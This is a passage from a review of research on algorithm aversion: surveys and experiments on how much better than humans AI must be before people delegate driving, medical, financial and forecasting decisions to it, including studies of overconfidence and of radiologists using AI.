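The third study tested the causal claim. Before answering, half the participants read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of three examples. They rated themselves 61 on average, compared with 73 for the others, and demanded less from a human driver. Shariff and colleagues detected no change in their demands on the self-driving car.

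This result counts against the model in the previous section, where confidence in one's own skill was the largest term. Perhaps respondents' skill should not have counted, since the ride would replace a taxi and not their own driving, but then it is odd that their demands on the human driver fell. People who have just read about overconfidence may also give a lower number because it seems expected of them, while still believing that they are excellent drivers. Their average was still well above 50. The result shows that a short warning does not lower the required advantage, but a real change in how people see their own driving might.

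Shariff and colleagues offer another reason why people may keep demanding so much of self-driving cars. They cite Koehler and Gershoff, who found that people react especially badly when a product meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. If companies sell self-driving cars mainly on safety, each crash becomes a similar betrayal, so Shariff and colleagues suggest that the industry should talk less about safety. They also consider the usual promise of 90% to 94% fewer deaths unfounded, because it assumes that self-driving cars would avoid every crash now blamed on human error and cause no new ones.

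### Medicine: comfort and a human check

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults about AI in healthcare. Pew is nonpartisan and funded mainly by its parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% would be comfortable. These answers mostly concern advice rather than delegation, since a doctor who uses AI may still make every decision.

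Another question in the same survey was more directly about delegation. For each of eight tasks, people said whether they were open to AI doing it alone, AI doing it with a human making the final review, or neither. For translating for a patient, 26% would let AI work alone and 52% wanted a human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let AI work alone and 46% were open to neither. Few people were open to AI making diagnoses on its own.

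These answers don't show how much better than humans AI must be, because Pew did not say how accurate the AI would be. Respondents had to guess, and many guessed low. When asked how AI in diagnosis and treatment would affect patients' health, 37% expected better results, 36% expected worse and 26% expected little difference. Someone who expects worse results could be uncomfortable with AI without being averse to algorithms, and might become more comfortable if their opinion of the AI improved.

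Among adults under 30, the share who expect worse results from AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, while people aged 65 and over became more optimistic. In Pasquini (2026), *Appendix*, Pew reports that 23% of adults under 30 are comfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 34% of those 65 and over. Acceptance may therefore not grow as younger patients replace older ones. People with more education and higher incomes were more comfortable.

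Other American polls from 2026 show how much the result depends on the question. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey published in November. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by a group of medical researchers. *Polls* (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2026) summarizes a national poll by the Ohio State University's medical center.

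| What the question described | Favorable answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One's doctor using AI | About 1 in 4 comfortable | Handler and colleagues |
| One's doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% comfortable | Yam and colleagues |
| AI as part of one's care | 42% open to it | Health Policy Institute of Ohio |
| AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable | Vaidya |

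Most people accept the AI in the last row, where it has the most authority. In the first two rows, fewer than a third are comfortable, even though a doctor is using the AI as a tool. The polls also differ in their samples and answer options, but the most likely explanation is that the Gallup question included a human who could step in, while the other questions left "using AI" undefined. That safeguard may be weaker than it sounds, since a clinician who can review a decision won't necessarily do so.

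Gallup also surveyed primary care clinicians. Only 36% believed that their patients were comfortable with decisions driven by AI, about 20 percentage points below what patients said, according to *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026). This belief could slow delegation, because a clinic that expects patients to object has a reason not to offer the system. Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI business, reports that 89% of providers had used AI in the past year and that 20% had received formal training in it.

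Some people also say they would not delegate certain decisions to AI at all. In Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, 62.9% said they would trust only a human to adjust their medicines. If they meant it literally, no reduction in errors would be enough. But respondents could choose "only a human" without knowing anything about the AI's record, and they may not have considered an AI that makes half as many mistakes as a human.

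Performance does seem to matter when people are told about it. *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, an article from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy & Innovation, describes a study that the institute helped fund. The study found that patients are more willing to accept medical AI when it performs at a high level, and far more comfortable when the system includes human oversight. The results suggest that patients would trade some accuracy for oversight, or the reverse. Policymakers would want to know how much of one patients would give up for the other.

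### Money and courts

Deciding health insurance claims was the task the fewest people in Pew's 2026 survey would hand to AI. A plausible reason is that the insurer chooses the system and gains financially when the system refuses a claim. A patient who suspects this may reject the AI even if they believe it is very accurate by the insurer's standards. Among Asian Americans, 65% were open to AI having some role in these decisions, compared with 40% of white and 39% of Black Americans.

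In 2018, Pew asked Americans about two computer programs that score people. One used many kinds of consumer data to help businesses decide whether to offer someone loans or other services, and 68% called it unacceptable. The other helped decide whether to grant prisoners parole, and 56% called it unacceptable. These majorities objected even though both programs would only advise, not make the decision.

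The 2018 answers predate modern chatbots, and people may feel differently now. The answers also came from the general public, few of whom will ever face a parole board. A prisoner who expects a harsh hearing might prefer an automated score, and a borrower who has always been turned down by bank staff might prefer a program. A national sample contains too few such people to show what they would want.

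### Stated answers and real choices

Surveys are most informative when they compare groups that differ in only one respect. Shariff and Liu each randomly assigned people to the human or the machine, so their finding that people ask more of the machine is credible even though the absolute numbers are not. Repeating the same question over several years is also informative. In the Ohio State poll, openness to AI in one's care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while AI improved a great deal.

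A single event can also change people's answers. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. Cars overall did not become much more dangerous in those six months, but people had a vivid death to think of. The online workers in the third study answered two months after the crash, so the crash may partly explain their average of 79.

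What people do can differ from what they say in either direction. In an April 2026 Gallup survey, only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of health information from AI, yet many were making decisions with it. People who state a high threshold for driverless cars may likewise ride in them anyway. Passengers now take driverless taxis every day, an option hardly anyone had in 2018. Equally, moving a slider to 75% does not commit anyone to riding, and someone who does so may still refuse a driverless car when one is available.

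Medicine still lacks even a rough threshold like the one for driving. Getting one would require adapting the Uber question to medical care. Half the respondents would choose the highest error rate they would accept from a human doctor, and the other half the highest they would accept from an AI system acting alone, for the same illness and with nobody else available. The ratio between the two groups' answers would still be hypothetical, but it would measure how much better people say the AI must be, which questions about comfort cannot do.

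## Laboratory choices between a person and an algorithm

Unlike most surveys, experiments let researchers fix how accurate an algorithm is, show people its record and pay them according to how well their choice turns out. But the decisions are small, usually forecasts worth a few cents or dollars.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the five experiments on which most later work builds. In three of them, participants in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania played admissions officers. They saw information about real business students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and forecast where each one had ranked on a combined measure of grades, reputation and early career success. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same information.

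The first experiment had 361 participants in four groups. One group forecast 15 students and learned the right answers, another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then had ten more students to forecast, and chose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. Participants could not change the model's forecasts afterwards, so choosing the model was full delegation.

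Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. People who had seen it make forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across the five experiments, more than four in five of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

People seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four experiments that tested this. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in both, and most of them chose the human.

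People also expected so much accuracy, from the model and from themselves, that almost any real performance would have disappointed them. In two experiments, online participants ranked American states by the number of airline passengers who departed from them. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model managed 6, and people managed about 2.

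### How much better the algorithm was

In the student task, the model's average error was 13% to 22% smaller than people's. In the airline task, it was almost 50% smaller. In both tasks, seeing the model err made people less willing to use it. Dietvorst and colleagues assumed that a large enough advantage would win people over, but they did not test one larger than these. They did not think it very urgent to find out how large it must be, because algorithms rarely beat human forecasters by more than the model did in these tasks. The question has become urgent in driving, at least, because Waymo's measured advantage is much larger.

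Their results are weak evidence that people are more willing to choose a model with a larger advantage. Their test statistics can be converted into a correlation, which would be 0 if seeing both records made no difference to the choice and 1 if it settled the choice. The correlation is about 0.38 in the first student experiment and about 0.15 in the larger airline experiment. So where the model halved the error, the effect of seeing it err was less than half as large. But the airline participants were online workers instead of students, and they bet on one forecast instead of ten, so the model's larger advantage may not be the reason.

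In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. So when the model halved the error, about half of the people who recognized that it was better chose it.

Betting on oneself instead of the model cost an average of 40 cents out of $1.78 in the first student experiment, and about 20 cents out of 49 cents in the larger airline experiment. As shares of the possible bonus, these losses exceed the 8% to 15% that Owens and colleagues' participants gave up to keep control. Many of Dietvorst's participants misjudged the odds, though, so their losses don't reflect only a preference for control.

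In the last experiment, 354 new participants chose between the model and the forecasts of an earlier participant. They too were less likely to choose the model after seeing it err, so pride in one's own skill cannot be the whole explanation. They chose the model more often than participants in other experiments who chose between it and their own forecasts. The model of delegation set out earlier predicts this difference, although comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

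### Small adjustments

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast students' percentiles on a standardized math test and told them that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model's. The share was 76% when they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts.

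A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. The model was used by 47% of those who could not adjust it, and by 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. A change of 2 percentiles is trivial next to an average error of 17.5, and participants with that limit changed the forecasts by only about 1.3. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them relied on the model.

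Giving people slight control raised acceptance by at least 21 percentage points without any improvement in the algorithm. In a third experiment, people who had worked with an adjustable model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the algorithm superior and more likely to choose an algorithm for later forecasts. A little control may therefore make people willing to delegate more later.

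Letting people slightly adjust an algorithm's output works only for decisions that come in degrees. A doctor can slightly change a recommended dose, and a lender can change an interest rate, but a judge can only accept or override a recommendation to release a defendant. The participants who could replace half of the forecasts also liked that option, but letting a person replace half of an AI's decisions may lose much of its advantage.

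The same research also shows that people may contribute little even when they nominally make the decision. Some participants saw the model's forecast for each student and could change it as much as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for participants who had to choose between the model and themselves and who forecast without seeing the model's answer.

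### The appeal of a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer another reason for choosing the human. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Dietvorst's business school, Chicago Booth, gives the example that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12. Someone who feels this way will like a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes far off.

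Suppose a person's disappointment grows with the square root of a forecast's error. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 16 the other half has an average error of 8 and causes an average disappointment of 2. An algorithm that is always off by 5 is more accurate on average but causes a disappointment of about 2.2, so this person would still choose the human. The person would switch only if the algorithm were always off by less than 4, which is half the human's average error.

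In experiments, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same expected earnings. They also became more likely to rely on themselves instead of an algorithm as the outcome became harder to predict, although the algorithm always used the best possible strategy. This was true even of people who recognized that the algorithm did better on average.

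People may also compare an algorithm with a goal rather than with the human it would replace. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who believed an algorithm would beat them still stuck with human forecasts when they learned that it usually missed their performance goal. For people who judge this way, even a large advantage over humans may not be enough. Someone whose goal is no crashes, for example, would reject a car that has 90% fewer crashes than human drivers.

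The taste for near-perfect answers seems unlikely to carry over to physical danger. In the laboratory, a wildly wrong forecast costs a participant at most a modest bonus, so there is little risk in choosing a forecaster whose accuracy varies. In surgery or driving, people fear the largest errors most, which should make a consistent machine more attractive. The finding probably applies better to investing and medical prognosis, where being exactly right is rare and impressive.

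### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people.

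Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 140 pounds, hears 163 and then says 150 has moved 10 of a possible 23 pounds, so the weight given to the advice is 0.43. On this task, the average was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for people's. The averages were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 for forecasts of whether two strangers would be attracted to each other. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people's advice to get more weight. When participants could choose an adviser for the weight-guessing task, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

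This contradicts Dietvorst's results less than it seems to. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make errors, and Dietvorst's participants who had seen none also tended to choose the model. Logg also compared an algorithm with another person, while Dietvorst mostly compared it with the participant. People typically move about a third of the way toward another person's advice when moving halfway would be more accurate, so a refusal to use an algorithm may reflect trust in oneself more than distrust of machines. Logg and colleagues tested this by reusing Dietvorst's airline task without showing participants any past performance. Participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was someone else's. The preference was also weaker among experienced forecasters.

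Even at a weight of 0.45, people gave more weight to their original view than to the advice, so someone can favor algorithmic advice without ever letting an algorithm decide.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another explanation from Castelo and colleagues, who suggest that Logg's participants made judgments for other people, while studies that found aversion asked people to decide for themselves. But Dietvorst's participants forecast strangers' careers, so this distinction does not explain the difference in results very well.

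### Subjective, personal and moral decisions

Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. How subjective a task seems can change. In one test on Facebook, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it said that objective data is the best way to choose a date, though clicking on an advertisement is very different from letting an algorithm make a decision. The project included four online laboratory studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000, much larger samples than in most of this research.

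If the same holds for high-stakes decisions, people should be more willing to delegate reading a scan than choosing between treatments with different side effects. But Logg's participants gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice even on romantic attraction, so people do not always trust algorithms less on subjective questions.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) argued that patients resist medical AI partly because they feel it cannot take account of what is particular to them. Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people dislike machines making moral decisions, partly because machines seem to have no mind. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, summarize both findings and the dispute over them. Pezzo and Beckstead replied to Longoni's team that patients prefer AI to a human provider as long as the AI is better, and objected that researchers often write as if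 no advantage could overcome aversion. Schaap and Bosse list Bigman and Gray's paper among the experiments in which people prefer whichever decision-maker should produce the better outcome. If Schaap and Bosse are right, a large enough advantage can overcome even moral discomfort, though this work does not establish how large it must be.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues kept the algorithm's advantage over human experts fixed and varied the imagined stakes. Participants at a German university imagined running a business that offered one of six services. Three were grave (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and evaluating criminal case files) and three were trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). In every scenario, the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and human experts 60%,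 so the algorithm failed 25% less often. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the human expert reduced their expected earnings by 40 cents.

The graver the scenario, the more often people chose the human. The researchers had expected people to think harder about grave decisions and choose the algorithm more often. Only the story varied, and the bonus was always €4. Participants may also have relied on their own view of real driverless cars or medical software rather than the stated 70%. Even so, the result suggests that a given advantage persuades fewer people when more is at stake.

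Earlier findings on this point are mixed. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found that the size of the consequences made no difference, though Filiz and colleagues point out that participants in that study were not offered a clearly better algorithm or paid for choosing well. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz compared people who imagined making a decision with people who imagined being affected by it. The perspective mattered in only one of three scenarios, allocating ventilators to Covid-19 patients. This is some evidence against the prediction that people making decisions will resist AI much more than the people affected by them.

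### Pooled results

Two 2025 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here a negative *d* means that people favored the human. At a *d* of −0.2, a randomly chosen person judging the AI gives a more favorable rating than a randomly chosen person judging the human about 44% of the time. At −0.7, this happens about 31% of the time.

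Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. They sorted decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans and by whether people think the decision requires personal treatment. Dividing the decisions at the median on each scale gives these averages:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
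|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People favored AI only when it seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. A capable AI scored 0.90 higher than a less capable one when there was less need for personal treatment, but only 0.04 higher when there was more. Removing outliers or keeping only the better-quality studies left the pattern much the same.

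This is discouraging for medicine because it suggests that people who want to be treated as individuals will not be much moved by evidence that the AI is better. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate system for detecting skin cancer. But the table compares different kinds of decisions, so it does not show what would happen if people came to see AI as much more capable at one of them, such as diagnosing skin cancer. Results also varied widely within each group. In the group that favored AI, the researchers would expect most new studies to fall between −0.26 and +0.66.

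Qin and colleagues also tested whether how analytical or emotional a decision is could replace their two scales, and no combination they tried predicted a preference for AI. This is some evidence that aversion does not depend mainly on how subjective a task is, although "analytical" and "objective" are not quite synonyms.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of *d* = −0.21. This aversion has shrunk over time and is close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of how competent the AI is. It is also smaller in more realistic experiments. Responses to AI were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management.

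The two teams disagree about robots. MIT Sloan reports that people were more favorable to physical machines, such as restaurant robots, than to intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. The teams may have classified the machines differently or included different studies. Qin's collection has no articles from after 2022, so it misses the years in which most people first used a chatbot.

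Many of the pooled experiments did not establish that the AI was better, so a negative *d* is not always algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about performance.

### Returns, losses and unrelated mistakes

Schaap and Bosse come closest to quantifying the preference for a human. In their first experiment, 211 British participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each offered an expected return of either 3% or 21% and either decided alone or left the final say to the participant. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

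When the algorithm offered 21% and the human 3%, the average was 6.2, and when the offers were reversed it was 1.8. With equal returns it was about 3.5, a slight lean toward the human. Overall, the researchers found no significant preference for either. If preferences change linearly with the return, the algorithm would need to offer about 3 percentage points more to offset that lean. Having the final say was worth about 4 points of return when the algorithm was advising and nearly 6 when the human was.

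These figures are rough because the experiment tested only two widely separated returns, but they suggest that a good system could offer enough of an advantage for people to choose it. In a second experiment, participants had £1 of real money to invest, and a third concerned dating. Across all three, with 841 participants, Schaap and Bosse found limited evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, and the weight people gave to control and results depended on the context.

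How a choice is presented can matter as much as the performance numbers. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* describes experiments in which people could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even after the AI had outperformed the human. When poor performance took away money they already had, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The researchers attribute this to people being more alert when they stand to lose something. But if the AI is better, people who delegate to both equally often still use the AI too little.

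Patients and passengers mostly think about what they could lose, so these results suggest that experiments with bonuses exaggerate how averse they would be to algorithms. Filiz's experiment suggests the opposite. In the first experiment, participants could lose their own money, while in Filiz's the grave consequences fell on imaginary customers.

An algorithm's mistakes on one task can also make people less likely to delegate another task to it, even one it performs without error. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 online participants predict how much water two fictional crops needed. For one crop, participants received a simple rule that made them fairly accurate. For the other, which was harder, they had to work out their own rule. They could delegate either prediction to an AI.

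Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops, and others had one that made systematic errors on one crop. When the AI erred on the hard crop, people delegated the easy one less, although its predictions for the easy crop were still the best possible. When the AI erred on the easy crop, they delegated the hard one more. Neither reaction made sense, because the AI's performance on one crop gave no information about its performance on the other.

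This is a problem for any scheme that divides work between people and AI case by case, as in Greenwood and colleagues' model. Real situations are less clear-cut than the experiment. A patient who sees a chatbot miscount the mugs in a photograph learns a little about how well it diagnoses, but a hospital with accuracy figures for each diagnosis doesn't need that evidence.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms and found an average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Promising examples include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. These methods do not make the algorithm more accurate, so part of the advantage people require of it depends on how it is presented.

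### From small bets to high stakes

The experiments that state or vary the algorithm's advantage do not add up to a single threshold.

| Experiment | Algorithm's advantage | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, student forecasts | 13% to 22% less error | Turned away after seeing it err |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline forecasts | Almost 50% less error | Turned away after seeing it err, but less sharply |
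| Filiz and colleagues | 25% fewer failures | Chose the human more often in graver scenarios |
| Schaap and Bosse | 21% return instead of 3% | Strongly preferred the algorithm |

None of these experiments raised the algorithm's advantage in steps, from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, to find the point at which most people switch to it. That experiment would be cheap and would answer the question more directly than anything in the table.

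Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A participant who gives up 20 or 40 cents to back a human might not do so if it meant losing a year's savings. On the other hand, Bartling and colleagues found that the premium people put on keeping a decision for themselves grew with the stakes, and people in Filiz's grave scenarios were more reluctant to use the algorithm. Unlike a patient reading a company's brochure, participants also had good reason to believe the accuracy figures the researchers gave them.

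Experiments that observe a single choice can't show how people's reliance on an algorithm changes with experience. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) note in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* that most studies observe people only once. Their own study followed 401 people who made financial predictions for 18 days. The effect of experience probably depends on how people encounter the algorithm's errors. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments saw the model miss on almost every forecast, because nobody can predict a student's rank exactly. A Waymo passenger can take hundreds of rides without being in a crash, and will mostly learn about the car's failures from the news.

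The aversion that Dietvorst found should therefore be strongest among people who regularly see an algorithm's errors, such as radiologists who check its readings every day or loan officers who see which of its approved borrowers default. Patients may never see the algorithms their doctors use, so they should be less affected.

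## Experiments on confidence in one's own judgment

In the model set out earlier, people's confidence in their own skill raised the advantage AI needs before they delegate more than any other term did. The experiments on algorithm aversion mostly recorded which forecaster people chose, without relating the choice to how far each person misjudged their own skill. Other researchers have measured skill, confidence and use of AI together, so their data can be used to check how much confidence matters.

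### Three kinds of overconfidence

People can overestimate their score, rank themselves too high, or be too certain of a particular answer. These errors affect delegation in different ways.

Suppose a doctor and her average colleague each read 90 out of 100 scans correctly, and an AI system reads 94 correctly. If the doctor thinks she gets 95 right and a vendor tells her that the AI gets 94, she will keep reading the scans herself. But suppose she thinks her colleagues also get 95 right, and the vendor instead tells her that the AI makes 40% fewer errors than the average doctor. Because she considers herself average, she expects the AI to make 40% fewer errors than she does, and her overestimate doesn't distort the comparison.

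People who overestimate their own score therefore need the AI to be better by a larger margin before they delegate, if they are told its accuracy as an absolute figure. When the figure compares the AI with the average person, as most safety figures for self-driving cars do, the margin grows if people rank themselves too high relative to others.

Excessive certainty matters most when a person reviews an AI's output case by case. A doctor who is 99% sure of readings that are right 80% of the time will tend to reject the AI when it correctly disagrees. She may do this even if she knows roughly how accurate she is overall.

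### How many people think they are better than average

Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 people. They measured how far people rated themselves above the average person, divided by the spread of those ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, their results imply these shares of people who put themselves above average:

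| What people rated | Size of the effect | Implied share above average |
|---|---|---|
| All characteristics | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 69% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |

The evidence is less secure for abilities, which matter most for delegation. Under the harshest assumption that Zell and colleagues made about unpublished studies, the effect for abilities fell from 0.51 to 0.09. The difference between easy and hard abilities comes from only seven samples, but it is very large.

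People tend to rate themselves below average at difficult tasks such as juggling and computer programming. The usual explanation is that they focus on how well they do the task themselves and forget that other people find it easy or hard too. Most people who drive every day find it easy, so they are likely to rank themselves high and demand a lot from a self-driving car. A patient looking at their own scan or a defendant reading a statute finds the task hard and may hand it over too readily. Professionals may be more like drivers, because they routinely do work that the public finds hard.

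People who rate themselves above average will bet money on it, so their ratings are not just boasting. But self-ratings are poor evidence of skill. An earlier synthesis cited by Zell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's ratings of their abilities and objective measures, which means the ratings account for only about 8% of the variation in measured ability.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

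Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people online to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. Two thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

The AI did better than about 94% of the people who worked alone. Its estimates raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Even so, 68% of those who saw the estimates would have done better by copying them.

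Of the people working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and on average their confidence was 10.6 points higher than their accuracy. The average participant was wrong about 34.5% of the time but acted as if they were wrong about 24% of the time. An AI would have to make about 31% fewer errors than this person to seem equally accurate to them. Adding this much overconfidence to the earlier formula, with the other illustrative values unchanged, raises the required advantage from 31% to about 58%. This probably overstates the effect, because people are often more realistic about their total score than about each answer.

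Caplin and colleagues focused mainly on *calibration*, or how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Among people of equal skill, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more from the AI, about a fifth of the average gain. People with low skill who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. The researchers measured skill and confidence on one set of photographs and the gain on another, so a run of lucky or unlucky answers could not by itself create the link between calibration and gain.

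### Illusions of competence

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested the same idea with logic questions. The 249 online participants answered each question, saw an AI's answer and could then change theirs. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who estimated it correctly. The overestimators ended with 45% of their answers right and the accurate estimators with 61%. The AI got about 67% right.

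This evidence is weaker than it looks because people's scores helped determine which group they were in. Someone who refuses good advice scores lower, so an ordinary guess about their score can become an overestimate. Stubbornness or bad luck on six questions could therefore produce the apparent overconfidence.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial that showed them the right answers to four questions and explained their mistakes. The average error in people's estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, a change small enough to be chance, but fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers suspect that the tutorial led the second group to overrate themselves relative to the AI. But both groups moved toward the overall average of 57%, which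 would have happened anyway if many people had ended up in their groups by luck.

A short warning about overconfidence did not lower the level of safety that Shariff and colleagues' participants demanded of a self-driving car. Two attempts to improve people's use of machines by correcting their self-ratings have now had disappointing results.

### Radiologists and a better algorithm

Professionals who know their work well might make better use of AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers judged their readings against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

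The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it saw only the X-ray. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their readings.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight. The radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI 0.26. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI provides entirely new evidence that should raise this to 67%. With these weights, the radiologist would raise it only to 34%.

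Giving the AI too little weight would make its predictions less helpful, but it cannot explain why they sometimes made readings worse. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist mildly suspicious and slightly raises the AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the two judgments rest partly on the same evidence. Radiologists tended to count that evidence twice, so uncertain predictions from the AI made them less accurate. The AI's help also made them less accurate when they had been confident, usually rightly, that nothing was wrong.

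Overconfidence does not obviously explain these results. The radiologists gave their own reading slightly less than the correct weight, and the findings held up when the researchers adjusted for radiologists whose stated probabilities were too high or too low. In terms of the earlier model, the problem looks more like doubt about the AI (a low *w*) than an inflated view of oneself (a high *s*). Yet only 16% of the radiologists said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

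Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found some role for confidence in the same data. Across 15 findings, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to their accuracy, gained about half a percentage point more. This extra gain is as large as the average gain, but is only one reading in 200. The link between radiologists' gains and whether they were overconfident or underconfident was too weak to distinguish from chance.

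Because the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment so badly, Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction for each case to work out whether the AI, the radiologist or both together should read it. The best policy usually gave a case to one or the other, and rarely to both. For cloudy areas in the lung, that policy has the AI alone decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, and about half even if the cost is very high.

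This is the division of labor in Greenwood and colleagues' model, with real doctors and images. It relies on the five specialists being right, and the researchers estimated the policy one condition at a time. The algorithm is also several years old, and a better one would presumably take a larger share.

### Why human review can lower accuracy

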